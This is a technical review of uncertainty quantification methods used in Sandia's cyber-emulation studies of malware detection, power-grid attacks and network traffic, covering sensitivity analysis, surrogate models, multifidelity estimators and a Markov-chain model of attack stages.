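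Tuning can hide a discrepancy. Suppose a real network produces 33 alerts in ten seconds and the model predicts 38. A discrepancy of −5 would account for this, but so would lowering the recognition rate from 0.95 to 0.825, since the network carries 40 packets with the signature in that time. If the true cause is that Snort skips packets when the network is busy, the lower rate will make the model's predictions wrong on other networks. On a quiet network with 100 ordinary packets a second and the same malware, Snort would inspect every packet and raise about 29 alerts in ten seconds, but the retuned model would predict 26. Independent evidence about θ helps to separate the two explanations, and the team had some in its recordings of real Emotet traffic.

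A smooth curve may also describe the discrepancy poorly near Snort's capacity limit, where a small increase in traffic can change the result abruptly. An experimenter would need more measurements there than elsewhere.

The measurements also have to come from the system of interest, or at least from something closer to it than the emulation. A discrepancy estimated from emulation runs would correct the model towards the emulator and leave in place any faults the two share. One practical option would be for the team to add the imitation malware packets to traffic recorded in a real office, replay the result to Snort on a physical machine, and compare the number of alerts with the model's prediction.

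Pinar and colleagues do not describe a discrepancy term for either mathematical model. The closest thing is a "drop rate multiplier" in the malware-traffic model, which multiplies the calculated share of skipped packets by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. The team chose this range by expert judgment rather than from real measurements. At the lowest capacity in the worked example, the multiplier would vary the result from about 1.7 to 2.1 alerts a second. When Snort can keep up, the calculated share of skipped packets is zero, so the multiplier has no effect even if the model is wrong about the traffic.

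## Varying uncertain inputs across many runs

The malware-traffic study had 12 uncertain inputs, including the drop rate multiplier. To see how much uncertain inputs matter together, an experimenter gives each one a range of plausible values, runs the experiment at many combinations of those values and examines the spread of the results. SECURE did this for its malware traffic and its power grid, and Stickland and colleagues did it in FORCE for an attack on an anonymity network.

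*SECURE Uncertainty Quantification Thrust* (Swiler, Debusschere and colleagues, 2019) describes inputs in two ways. If each input has a probability distribution, the output has one too, and the experimenter can report its average or its 95th percentile. If each input has only an interval, from its lowest to its highest plausible value, the output is also an interval, with no indication of which values are more likely.

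### Choosing the settings

A full factorial design runs every combination of the chosen input values. In their paper on designing cyber experiments, Swiler and colleagues tried one on an attack that makes a name server flood a victim with large replies. They varied the server's link speed (three values), processor cores (five), memory (four) and whether it logged requests (two). The 3 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 120 runs took 12 hours.

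Each value of an input appears with every combination of the others, so the experimenter can find an input's main effect by comparing averages. Memory had no effect on the server's processor load or the traffic reaching the victim, while logging reduced both. Extra cores lowered the processor load but increased the traffic to the victim, presumably because a faster server answers more requests. The design also reveals interactions between inputs. In this experiment, the effect of logging on processor load depended on the number of cores.

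The number of runs soon becomes impractical. Twelve inputs with two values each have 4,096 combinations, which take about 17 days at the same six minutes per run. With five values each, there are 244 million combinations. A fractional factorial design uses only a selected subset of the combinations, but it gives less information about interactions between inputs.

Monte Carlo sampling instead draws every input at random from its distribution, for as many runs as the experimenter can carry out. Latin hypercube sampling reduces the gaps and clusters that random draws leave. For ten runs, it divides each input's range into ten slices of equal probability, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles the values so that every run gets a random combination. Suppose the output equals one input, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Ten Monte Carlo runs estimate the average output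 with a standard error of 0.09, compared with 0.009 for ten Latin hypercube runs. The improvement is smaller when inputs interact, and Latin hypercube sampling does not reduce run-to-run noise.

SECURE's rule of at least ten settings per uncertain input would require 120 settings for the twelve inputs of the malware traffic. The team's own emulation study used 40 settings for five inputs, slightly fewer than the rule requires. Pinar and colleagues give no derivation for the number ten, and it is a poor guide for rare results, since only about six of 120 runs would lie above the 95th percentile. Replicates of each setting would add further runs.

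Some experimenters cannot do even one run per input. Swiler, Debusschere and colleagues compared three designs for studying 14 inputs in eight runs. All three scored zero on a standard measure of how much information a design provides about the inputs' separate effects, because no design can determine 14 unknown effects from eight results.

### Polynomial chaos expansion

The team used polynomial chaos expansion to rank its 12 inputs. This method approximates the output with a sum of simple polynomials in the inputs, chosen so that the share of the output's variance due to each input is easy to calculate.

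Take the number of malicious packets per second, which is the number of infected machines, n, times the packets each one sends, r. In the team's study, n is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 10, so it has an average of 5 and a variance of 10. The packet rate r is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 10, so it has an average of 7 and a variance of 3. The first step is to rescale both inputs to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1:

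a = (n − 5)/√10 and b = (r − 7)/√3

The product then becomes

n × r = 35 + 22.1a + 8.7b + 5.5ab

The constant, 35, is the average output. Each of the other terms averages zero, as does the product of any two of them, so their variances add. The variance of each term is its unrounded coefficient squared, which gives 490 for a, 75 for b and 30 for ab, or 595 in total. An input's main-effect index is the share of the total variance that comes from terms containing only that input. It is 490/595 = 0.82 for the number of infected machines and 0.13 for the packet rate. The remaining 0.05 comes from their interaction.

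With a real model, the experimenter does not know the coefficients in advance and estimates them by running the model at sampled settings and fitting a regression, adding squares, cubes and further products where the output is nonlinear. The polynomials have to match the input distributions. Treating n as continuous between 0 and 10, for example, would have given it a variance of 8.3 instead of 10. The team therefore used polynomials built for the exact values a discrete input can take, and added them to PyApprox, an open-source package. Sandia National Laboratories' *Uncertainty Quantification* page shows the method applied to the number of requests a web server can handle.

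A third-order expansion in 12 inputs has up to 455 coefficients. Fitting all of them would take at least 455 input settings, or about 20 hours of emulation at one run per setting. The team instead fitted the expansion to its mathematical model of the malware traffic.

### Which inputs drive the alerts

Pinar and colleagues report these main-effect indices for the number of alerts after five seconds:

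| Input | All alerts | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Number of infected machines | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| Malware packets per infected machine | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Share of malware packets with the signature | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Share of ordinary packets with the signature | 0.00 | 0.51 |
| Ordinary traffic per machine | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Snort's capacity | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Processors busy with other programs | 0.01 | 0.00 |
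| Each of the other five inputs | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Remainder | 0.02 | 0.28 |

The remaining 0.28 for false alarms probably comes almost entirely from interaction between the inputs. The number of false alarms is roughly the amount of ordinary traffic times the share of it that contains the signature, so a high share adds many more false alarms on a busy network than on a quiet one. Multiplying the two inputs over the team's ranges gives indices of 0.47 and 0.23, with 0.31 for the interaction, close to the published figures. Random noise does not contribute, because the mathematical model calculates the average number of alerts directly.

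The same check works less well for all alerts, giving the same order for the top three inputs but indices of 0.74, 0.11 and 0.07. The published figures would fit better if the number of infected machines had varied more, relative to its average, than the team's input table shows. Pinar and colleagues don't say how many samples they used or how well the expansion fitted, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the figure of 0.87.

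In an emulation, noise would add to the remainder. The average number of false alarms in five seconds is only about 0.3, so if alerts arrive at random, chance would cause about half the variance between single runs and roughly halve every index for false alarms. An experimenter who ranks inputs from single emulation runs could dismiss an important input because noise hides its effect. Averaging ten replicates at each setting would cut the share of variance due to chance to about a tenth.

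### Lost load on the power grid

The power-grid study varied how malware attacked, which is much harder to describe with a number. The team ran the CRASHOVERRIDE malware 800 times against part of the artificial Texas grid, varying which of the 49 field devices it targeted and two settings for how it switched equipment on and off. Each run had 30 seconds of normal operation and two minutes of attack. The team disabled the devices' protective functions to make the malware's effect clear, so the losses may be larger than a protected grid would suffer.

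Lost load tended to rise with the number of devices attacked, but it varied widely among groups of the same size, especially small ones. Four devices could cause a large loss or a small one, depending on which four they were. This scatter differs from run-to-run noise, since repeating the attack on the same four devices would not produce it. Which devices were attacked mattered more than how many, but 49 devices form more than 500 trillion possible groups, so the team could not run them all.

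A line through the average losses says little about the severe cases that a grid operator plans for. The team therefore also fitted lines to several percentiles, including

95th percentile of lost load = 440.18 + 27.10 × number of devices attacked

This method, quantile regression, places the line so that about 95 percent of the runs fall below it. The fitting gives a run above the line 19 times as much weight as one equally far below it. Pinar and colleagues wanted to use the formula in studies of the whole attack, as a less extreme alternative to the worst case.

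The formula predicts a loss of 440 even when the malware attacks no devices, so a straight line must be wrong for very small groups. Only about 40 of the 800 runs lie above the line, fewer than one for each possible number of devices. The percentile also describes an attacker who picks targets at random. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, Pinar and colleagues compared 1,000 random attacks of each size with the worst attack their optimization could find. The worst attacks could do far more damage than even the extreme random ones.

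### Smooth surrogates and abrupt changes

A surrogate would let an experimenter try thousands of settings after a few hundred emulation runs. McKenzie, Tarman and Lamb (2020) tested this in *Uncertainty Quantification for Cyber-Physical PWR Experiments*, using an emulated control network connected to a simulated pressurizer, the vessel that regulates pressure in a hypothetical nuclear reactor. An attacker sent false settings to the vessel's heater, its sprayer or both. They measured whether a pressure difference exceeded one megapascal within two minutes.

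McKenzie and colleagues used a Gaussian process, a flexible curve with a margin of error that widens away from the observed results. In its standard form, the curve passes through every result with no margin of error there. That suits a deterministic simulation but not an emulation, where repeated runs give different results. They therefore fitted the curve to the probability of crossing the limit, so that runs at similar settings could have different outcomes.

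McKenzie and colleagues chose 250 settings by Latin hypercube sampling, and each run took at least seven minutes. The surrogate took less than 0.7 seconds per setting. It showed a low probability of crossing the limit for sprayer settings below about 40 on a scale of 0 to 100, and a sharp rise above that. They regard dips in the curve at higher settings, around individual runs that had stayed below the limit, as signs of overfitting, where the curve follows noise. They judged the surrogate by eye and did not formally validate it.

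None of the 83 runs that targeted only the heater crossed the limit, and the Gaussian process could not handle this. McKenzie and colleagues replaced it with a single probability of crossing for all heater settings, initially treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The resulting estimate averages 1.2 percent, with a 95 percent upper limit of about 3.5 percent.

Polynomials have similar trouble with abrupt changes. Suppose that an attack always fails if it lasts less than 50 seconds and always succeeds if it lasts longer, and that all durations from 0 to 100 seconds are equally likely. The best-fitting cubic polynomial gives the correct overall success rate of 50 percent and accounts for 86 percent of the variance. But it predicts a 23 percent chance of success at 40 seconds and a 111 percent chance at 83 seconds. A smooth surrogate can be adequate for estimating an average or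 ranking inputs but badly wrong near a threshold.

### Designing for Resilience through Emulation

A later three-year Sandia project, Designing for Resilience through Emulation (DRE), built a general tool for running such studies, which SECURE had not done. The tool connects Dakota, which chooses the settings, to software that runs the emulation and scores how well the system keeps working under attack. *DRE* (Thorpe, Coffey and colleagues, 2025) describes two trials, neither of which went as planned.

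The first experiment used an emulated refuelling station at a port, where a worm spread from the office network to the control system. The team varied how often infected machines contacted the attacker's server and how much random delay the worm added between steps. They expected the score to change steadily with both inputs, but hour-long runs showed almost no relationship.

The worm spread in an unpredictable order and sometimes reinfected machines until they ran short of memory. These effects changed the time of the final attack far more than the two inputs did, so the study could not show whether the inputs mattered. The researchers had wrongly assumed that the model would give the same result every time.

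Thorpe and colleagues now recommend a noise study before any other analysis. The experimenter runs the simplest version of the model repeatedly with all inputs held constant, then adds one layer of complexity at a time and repeats the runs. Any new variation must come from the latest layer. Checking several settings is also useful, because noise can differ between them. If the source is a software bug, it needs fixing, but variation that would also occur in the real system should stay in the model. The experimenter can ignore noise that is small compared with the effects of the inputs.

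The second trial followed this advice. It used an emulated control network for a nine-node power grid that loses a generator and some of its lines. To prevent a wider blackout, the control system must tell two regions to disconnect some customers, and the attacker floods the network to block the command. The inputs were the flood's start time and duration. In a noise study with 16 runs of each of ten configurations, the flood blocked the command in some runs but not in others with the same settings. The team decided to keep this variation.

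The team then ran 36 settings with 40 replicates each, but had so much trouble processing the data that the first analysis used only three replicates per setting. The scores changed abruptly between success and failure. The team trained several kinds of surrogate on three-quarters of the data and tested them on the rest. A Gaussian process did best, but all performed poorly. On a second data set, with more settings but fewer total runs, one surrogate's predictions looked reasonable, but its 99 percent confidence intervals were very wide.

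The small number of replicates may be part of the problem. In the first analysis, every score was 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 because it was the share of successes in three runs. If the true chance of success at a setting is 50 percent, all three runs will agree a quarter of the time, making the outcome look certain. The standard error is 29 percentage points with three runs and 8 with 40. Using all the replicates would show more clearly where a real cliff is and how steep it is, but would not remove it.

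Thorpe and colleagues had also used their knowledge of the attack to choose inputs and scores that should have produced a smoother surface, so conditions favoured a surrogate. They suggest trying methods that can represent jumps. The trial also showed the value of spot checks before the main study, using five to ten runs at a few contrasting settings. These checks exposed several bugs, including one in the attack software.

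### Where the input distributions come from

All these methods take the input distributions as given. For the malware traffic, the two inputs that matter most for false alarms had weak support. The share of ordinary packets with the signature came from expert judgment. The upper limit for ordinary traffic was the most the team's traffic generator could produce, though Pinar and colleagues say it is comparable to congested conditions in other studies.

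Even if the ranges are right, the shape of a distribution can change the conclusions. The team gave the signature share a log-uniform distribution, in which a value between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 is as likely as one between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. Another expert might have made all values in the same range equally likely. Multiplying the inputs as before gives:

| Assumption about the signature share | Average false alarms in five seconds | Index, signature share | Index, ordinary traffic |
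|---|---|---|---|
| Log-uniform | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| All values equally likely | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Intervals for all inputs | 0.002 to 5 | None | None |

The second assumption more than doubles the average and reverses the ranking. An administrator who relied on the first would try to make the signature more specific, while one who relied on the second would worry about traffic volume. A sample of real office traffic could show which assumption is right. The intervals in the last row are too wide to be very useful for planning, but they show how much of the apparent precision came from the assumed distributions.

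Changing the ranges can have an even larger effect. For its later emulation study of five inputs, the team lowered the share of malware packets with the signature from 10–20 percent to 1–2.5 percent and allowed more ordinary traffic. In the same multiplication with these ranges, the two inputs for ordinary traffic account for about 90 percent of the variance in all alerts, though they hardly mattered in the original ranking.

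The reactor study's combined results give a 35.7 percent probability that an attack would cross the pressure limit. This assumes that the attacker is equally likely to target the heater, the sprayer or both, and equally likely to send any setting from 0 to 100. The probability rises to about 53 percent if the attacker never targets the heater alone, and falls to about 1 percent if the attacker always does. McKenzie and colleagues also report the results for each target separately, which are more useful to a reader who doubts the assumption. An attacker who understood the system would not choose at random, and could pick a sprayer setting that, according to the surrogate, is very likely to make the pressure cross the limit.

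## Combining few emulation runs with many cheap model runs

A multifidelity estimator bases its answer on the emulation and uses a model that needs little compute only to correct for an unrepresentative sample of emulated settings. Replacing the emulation with that model would carry the model's errors into the answer. SECURE tried a multifidelity estimator on its malware traffic, combining 40 emulated settings with 86,840 evaluations of the mathematical model.

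### How the estimator works

Suppose the team draws 40 settings at random and the emulation averages 4.4 alerts over them. The mathematical model averages 5.0 alerts at the same 40 settings, but 4.5 over a very large number of settings drawn in the same way. The 40 settings evidently include a disproportionate number of noisy networks, so the emulation's average is probably too high as well. If both models respond equally strongly to the settings, the natural correction is to subtract 0.5, which gives 3.9.

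In general,

estimate = H − w × (L_shared − L_all)

where H is the emulation's average over N settings, L_shared is the cheap model's average over the same N settings, and L_all is its average over r × N settings, including the original N. The number r is the oversampling ratio, and w is a weight that the experimenter chooses.

Errors in the cheap model can make the estimate less precise, but they don't bias it. If the model predicts three alerts too many at every setting, both of its averages rise by three and the difference is still 0.5. If it doubles every count, the difference becomes 1.0, and halving the weight gives 3.9 again. Both averages have the same expected value, however wrong the model is, so their difference averages zero over many repetitions of the experiment. The estimate therefore averages out to the emulation's true mean, as *Enabling risk and reliability analysis in next-generation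 computational tools via multifidelity methods* (2026) also points out.

The emulation and the model must share settings, as *Analytically Optimal Sample Allocations for Nested Multivariate Multifidelity Control Variate Estimators* (2026) explains. If the team ran the model at 40 other settings, the difference would contain no information about the emulated settings, and subtracting it would only add noise.

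### The best weight and its sign

Let σH and σL be the standard deviations of the two models' results across settings, and ρ the correlation between them. L_all is a mixture of L_shared and the average over the other (r − 1) × N settings, so

L_shared − L_all = (1 − 1/r) × (L_shared − L_other)

L_shared and L_other are independent, which makes the variance of the whole difference (1 − 1/r) × σL²/N. Its covariance with H is (1 − 1/r) × ρσHσL/N. The variance of the estimate is therefore

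variance = (1/N) × [σH² + (1 − 1/r) × (w²σL² − 2wρσHσL)]

This is smallest when w = ρσH/σL. Substituting that weight gives

variance = (σH²/N) × [1 − ρ²(1 − 1/r)]

The emulation alone would have a variance of σH²/N, so the bracket is the share of the variance that remains.

Pinar and colleagues print the formula with a plus sign in front of the weight and say that the weight approaches 1 as the models approach perfect agreement. With a plus sign, it should approach −1. *Exploration of multifidelity approaches for uncertainty quantification in network applications* (Geraci, Swiler and colleagues, 2019) includes the minus sign in its formula for the weight, so the final report probably gives the weight's size without its sign. A reader who used the printed formula with a weight of +1 would get 4.9 alerts in the example instead of 3.9. The estimator would still be unbiased, but at a correlation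 near 1 its variance would be almost four times that of the emulation alone.

### How many cheap runs to add

Suppose one emulated setting costs C times as much as one cheap setting. The total cost, in emulated settings, is N × (1 + r/C). More cheap runs lower the variance but leave less of the budget for emulation. The best compromise minimizes the product of variance and cost, which is proportional to

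[1 − ρ² + ρ²/r] × (1 + r/C)

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

r = √(C × ρ²/(1 − ρ²))

*Survey of multifidelity methods in uncertainty propagation, inference, and optimization* (2018) stresses that both cost and correlation matter. The formulas show how much:

| Correlation | Least variance possible, compared with emulation alone | Corresponding standard error | Cost ratio C above which the method pays |
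|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 91% | 95% | 42 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 87% | 14 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 71% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 44% | 2.5 |
| 0.98 | 4% | 20% | 1.5 |

If the outputs of the two models have a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited runs of the lower-fidelity model would narrow the confidence interval by only 13 percent. Large gains require correlations above about 0.9.

### The malware-traffic case

The high-fidelity data came from the five-input emulation study, which covered 40 settings with ten replicates each. Each run takes 162 seconds, so one setting takes 1,620 seconds. The mathematical model has no random noise, so it needs no replicates and takes about 0.01 seconds per setting. Emulating a setting therefore takes about 162,000 times as long as evaluating it with the model.

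Pinar and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same 40 settings and chose r for the number of alerts after ten seconds, which called for the most cheap runs. The result was 2,171 × 40 = 86,840 evaluations. These take about 14 minutes, or 0.53 of the cost of one emulated setting, for a total of 40.53. (The final report calls this a fraction of a single emulation run, but the "run" here is a set of ten replicates lasting 27 minutes.)

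The correlation ρ can be calculated from the chosen ratio. Squaring 2,171 and dividing by 162,000 gives 29.1, which equals ρ²/(1 − ρ²), so ρ² is 29.1/30.1, or about 0.97. The variance is then 3.4 percent of what emulation alone would give, and the standard error is 18 percent of its emulation-only value. To match this with emulation alone, the team would have needed about 1,190 settings and 22 days of running time.

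According to the final report, the standard deviation of the alert counts after ten seconds is about 92 percent of their mean. With 40 emulated settings, the team's 99.7 percent confidence interval extends about 44 percent either side of the mean. The multifidelity estimate reduces this to about 8 percent with 14 minutes of extra computing.

The formulas also suggest that two emulated settings, with enough model runs, could match the precision of 40 emulated settings alone. But two settings are too few to estimate the correlation, because a straight line always fits two points perfectly.

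### Noise lowers the correlation

Run-to-run noise in one model is unrelated to noise in the other, so it weakens the correlation between them. If k is a model's noise variance divided by its variance between settings, and m is the number of replicates it averages at each setting, then

observed ρ² = noise-free ρ² / [(1 + kH/mH) × (1 + kL/mL)]

where H and L again stand for the emulation and the cheap model.

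Geraci, Swiler and Debusschere (2021), in *MultiFidelity UQ sampling for Stochastic Simulations*, tested this effect on a problem with one input, x, between −1 and 1. The high-fidelity model returns 5x⁵ and the low-fidelity model returns x³. At x = 1 the low-fidelity result is a fifth of the high-fidelity one, but without noise ρ² is 0.95. They then added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the high-fidelity model and 0.9 to the low-fidelity model. By the formula above, ρ² falls to 0.10 with one replicate of each model and rises to 0.58 with ten replicates of each and 0.90 with a hundred.

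They went on to ask how many replicates of the cheap model the malware study would need if that model were noisy too. They treated the mathematical model as a generator of random alert counts, at 0.001 seconds per replicate, and compared three ways of adding cheap runs to the same 40 emulated settings:

| Cheap replicates per setting | Oversampling ratio | Total cost in emulated settings | Variance left at 1 second | At 5 seconds | At 10 seconds |
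|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,762 | 41 | 42.5% | 9.1% | 5.0% |
| 10 | 11,537 | 43 | 42.4% | 9.0% | 4.9% |
| 274 | 421 | 43 | 29.7% | 5.6% | 3.4% |

With 274 replicates, the estimator removes 70 to 97 percent of the variance, compared with roughly 60 to 95 percent with ten. Using the same amount of computation to run more settings instead, as in the middle row, removes almost no additional variance. The ratio r is already so large that only the correlation limits the reduction, and running more settings does not raise the correlation.

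Geraci and his co-authors chose 274 because it minimizes the computation needed at the one-second mark, the time that requires the most replicates. Their published results imply that any number from 100 to 500 would have needed at most about 2 percent more computation than the minimum.

The one-second count is the weak case because few alerts have occurred by then. As a run continues, the differences between settings grow in proportion to time, while random noise in the count grows only with the square root of time. The table implies that the noise variance of a single run of the mathematical model is about 2.4 times the variance between settings after one second, but only about 0.2 times after ten. Noise in the emulation also lowers ρ². If emulated runs are as noisy as those of the mathematical model, even a perfect model could not achieve a ρ² above about 0.81 at one second, because averaging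 ten emulation replicates still leaves some noise.

Replicates help at the 40 settings shared with the emulation because noise in the faster model weakens the correction there. The other settings only have to provide a precise overall average, and one run per setting is the most efficient way to estimate that, as shown earlier. Geraci and his co-authors used the same number of replicates at every setting, for a total of 4.6 million runs of the faster model. By the same formulas, 274 replicates at each shared setting and single runs at 40,000 others would leave almost exactly the same variance with about 51,000 runs. That would save an hour and a quarter here, and far more with a slower substitute for the emulation, such as an ns-3 simulation.

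In *Analysis of the Challenges in Developing Sample-Based Multi-fidelity Estimators...* (2024), Sandia researchers later extended the theory to several noisy models at once and compared how much noise harms each type of estimator.

### Tests on web traffic

Before the malware study, Geraci, Swiler and colleagues tried the method on a network with one client requesting pages from one server. Their first test used ns-3 for both models. The slow version transferred 16 MB pages and took 20 minutes. The fastest version made ten requests for 500-byte pages and took 0.15 seconds. The uncertain inputs were the link speed, from 5 to 500 Mbit/s, and the delay, from 1 to 3 milliseconds.

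The second test combined minimega emulation with ns-3. The inputs were the link speed and a page size between 500 bytes and 16 MB, and the quantity of interest was the number of requests completed per second. The emulation made 100 requests and averaged ten repetitions. The two simulations were much simpler:

| Model | Requests | Delay | Cost relative to emulation | Correlation with emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
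| ns-3, longer version | 10 | 50 ms | 0.016 | 0.86 |
| ns-3, shorter version | 1 | 5 ms | 0.002 | 0.90 |

The shorter simulation correlated better with the emulation although it took an eighth as much computation. The delay is a likely reason, because a wait of 50 milliseconds per request limits the client to about 20 requests a second even on a fast link, which hides much of the effect of link speed. In the 2021 talk, Geraci and his co-authors treat such settings as parameters to tune for the highest correlation. The experimenter can tune the simulation this way because it does not have to be realistic, but not the emulation, whose settings define the quantity the experimenter wants to know.

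In *Exploration of multifidelity UQ strategies for network applications* (2019), Geraci, Crussell and colleagues worked through an example for SECURE's advisory board. They added 5,415 of the shorter simulations to 500 emulated settings, which brought the total computation to the equivalent of 511 emulated settings, and reported that 23 percent of the variance remained. Swiler and colleagues later described the gain as a fourfold reduction in variance for the same computational budget.

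This example does not use the best number of simulations. The slides list oversampling ratios of 4.69 for the longer simulation and 10.83 for the shorter, but the formula on the same slides gives about 13 and 46. The listed values come from inverting the fraction ρ²/(1 − ρ²). The mistake does not bias the estimate, and it increases the variance only modestly. At a ratio of 10.83, about 26 percent of the variance remains, by the variance formula. A ratio of 46 would make the remaining variance about 16 percent lower for the same total budget.

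The benefit of adding the longer simulation to the shorter one is hard to predict from the published correlations. If the means of both simulations were known exactly, the shorter one alone would leave 19 percent of the variance, and the published correlations imply that the pair would leave 14 percent. But the two simulations have a correlation of 0.99 with each other, so the best weights depend on small differences between them. The pair would leave 17 percent if the true correlation were 0.985 and only 6 percent if it were 0.995, and both correlations round to the published value or very nearly so.

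A journal version of this work, *Exploration of multifidelity UQ sampling strategies for computer network applications*, covers several network problems of increasing difficulty and reports that the multifidelity estimator was more efficient than emulation alone on all of them. This is encouraging, but for each problem the researchers could build a simulation that correlated reasonably well with the emulation.

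### The correlation is itself an estimate

An experimenter has to estimate the correlation from a pilot study, in which both models run at the same settings. In *Sample correlation adjustments for robust Multi-fidelity Monte Carlo under limited pilot sampling* (2026), Stanley, Coons and colleagues note that tight budgets often allow only 5 to 20 pilot settings. They found that errors in the estimated correlation accounted for about 74 percent of the variation in the estimator's loss of efficiency, and errors in the two standard deviations accounted for the rest.

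SECURE's pilot was larger. If the results were roughly normally distributed, an observed correlation of 0.983 from 40 settings would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.968 to 0.991. The remaining variance could then be anywhere from 1.8 to 6.4 percent, not exactly 3.4, and the interval of plus or minus 8 percent could be as narrow as plus or minus 6 or as wide as plus or minus 11. With a pilot of ten settings, the remaining variance could be anywhere from 0.8 to 14 percent. Alert counts are skewed, with a few busy settings producing most of the alerts, so the real uncertainty is probably larger.

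The problem gets worse with several low-fidelity models. In tests with three of them, Stanley and colleagues found that after a small pilot, the predicted variance of the most flexible estimators could be a tenth of the true value. The predicted error of the simplest estimator, which SECURE used, was much more realistic even with about five pilot settings. They propose adjusting the estimated correlation to limit the worst expected loss over all the values that are plausible given the pilot data. *Bayesian Covariance Uncertainty for Adaptive Pilot-Sampling Termination in Multi-fidelity Uncertainty Quantification* (Coons, 2025) addresses when to stop the pilot, since every pilot run uses up some of the budget for the final estimate.

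SECURE reduced the number of emulation runs it needed by reusing its 40 pilot settings in the final estimate. This slightly weakens the guarantee that the estimate is unbiased. According to *Active Pilot Sampling for Multi-fidelity Estimation in Stochastic Optimization* (2026), that guarantee requires weights that are independent of the final samples, and a weight fitted to the same 40 settings partly follows their chance variation. The effect is probably small with 40 settings and one weight, and the team could easily avoid it without extra emulation. They could split the settings into two halves, calculate a weight from each half, apply it to the other half and average the two results.

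### Rare and yes-or-no outcomes

The benefit of combining runs from two models depends on how strongly their outputs correlate for the exact quantity of interest. Two models can give nearly the same average number of alerts but differ in which settings produce an extreme number.

Suppose a dangerous outcome occurs at 2 percent of settings in the emulation and 2 percent in the low-fidelity model, but only half of those settings are the same. If each setting counts as 1 when the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise, the correlation between the two models is (0.01 − 0.02²)/(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.49. Even unlimited low-fidelity runs would then reduce the variance of the estimated probability by only 24 percent. There is also a 45 percent chance that the outcome would not occur at any of the 40 emulated settings in a pilot, which would make it impossible to estimate the correlation from the pilot. Geraci,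 Swiler and colleagues listed tails and risk measures among their future work.

Common outcomes can be difficult too if each run ends simply in success or failure. Suppose a fast model gives exactly the right probability of success at every setting, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 20 and 80 percent. Their variance is 0.03, while the variance of a single success or failure is 0.25. The squared correlation between the model and single emulation runs is therefore 0.12, so even a perfect model removes only 12 percent of the variance. The rest comes from chance within each setting, which no fast model can predict. Averaging ten replicates at each setting raises the squared correlation to 0.58, but requires ten times as many emulation runs per setting.

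### A narrow interval around the emulator's mean

Geraci, Swiler and colleagues state that they treat the emulation as unbiased and aim only to reduce the variance. Their method, like extra emulation runs, does not reduce bias, so a faulty virtual network card or an unrealistic traffic pattern would shift the multifidelity estimate as much as it shifts the emulation's own average.

Such a shift matters more when the interval is narrower. Suppose the emulation's true mean after ten seconds is 10 percent higher than the mean in a real office. The interval from 40 emulated settings alone, plus or minus 44 percent, would include the real value about 99 percent of the time. The multifidelity interval, plus or minus 8 percent, would include it only about a third of the time, although both are nominally 99.7 percent confidence intervals. Once the sampling error is this small, a day spent comparing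 the emulation with physical machines or recorded office traffic would be more useful than another day of runs to reduce the variance further.

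## Joining attack steps into one probability of success

SECURE measured each step of its attack separately, but a utility wants to know how likely the whole attack is to succeed. The team joined the steps with a Markov chain, which represents the attack as random moves among a fixed set of states. The chance of each move depends only on the current state, not on how the attacker got there or how long they have been there.

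In the team's early version of the model, an attacker looking for vulnerable field devices has a 32 percent chance of finding one in each hour, and the defender has a 50 percent chance of detecting the attacker. In the remaining 18 percent of cases neither happens, and the next hour begins with the same odds. The attacker's chance of finding a device before being detected is therefore 0.32/(0.32 + 0.50), or 39 percent.

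### Nine states

The formulation comes from Outkin, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Defender Policy Evaluation and Resource Allocation Using MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Data*. They began with a list of conditions that the attacker has to meet, each taking a random amount of time, and turned it into a chain of nine states with these hourly probabilities:

| State | What happens in it | Attacker advances | Attacker stays | Defender detects |
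|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Start | The attacker begins an attempt | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Email | A malicious email reaches a user | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 3. Link | The user follows the link | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| 4. Execution | Malware runs on the user's computer | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 5. Address | The malware looks for an engineer's workstation | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 6. Message | The malware contacts the attacker's server | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
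| 7. Move | The malware moves to the workstation | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 8. Scan | The malware looks for field devices | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| 9. Ready | The attacker can now disrupt the grid | – | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Detection in any state sends the attacker back to Start. A real defender might undo only part of the attack, for example by cleaning one computer. Outkin and colleagues say the model could include this but would need more data.

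The team used two measures of the attacker's success. Mean time to success is the average time from Start to the first arrival in Ready, including time spent on failed attempts. The ready fraction is the share of an endless campaign that the attacker spends in Ready, able to strike but not yet striking.

Both follow from the table. The chance of getting from Start to Ready without detection is the product of the chances of eventually passing each state:

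0.95 × 0.25 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.39 = 0.039

An attempt lasts 3.9 hours on average before it reaches Ready or fails, and the attacker needs about 25 attempts, so

mean time to success = 3.9/0.039 = 100 hours

Once in Ready, the attacker stays for an average of 1/0.05 = 20 hours, so

ready fraction = 20/(100 + 20) = 17 percent

### Where the probabilities came from

Outkin and colleagues took the values in the table from expert judgment and from published research, such as a finding that people open about 30 percent of phishing emails. They call the values rough approximations, and none came from an experiment.

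To fill in a row, the researchers estimated how long the attacker would need for the step, calculated the chance of finishing within an hour, and multiplied it by the chance of avoiding detection during that hour. In the three states where the attacker can wait (Link, Address and Scan), the printed values all fit an exponentially distributed time with an average of one hour. That gives a 63 percent chance of finishing within an hour. In the Scan row, multiplying 0.63 by the 0.50 chance of avoiding detection gives the printed 0.32. Three different tasks are unlikely to take the same average time, so the one-hour average looks like a placeholder.

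The multiplication also assumes that success and detection are independent within a step. They are not independent in a scan, because the probes that find vulnerable devices also cause the refused connections that Snort counts.

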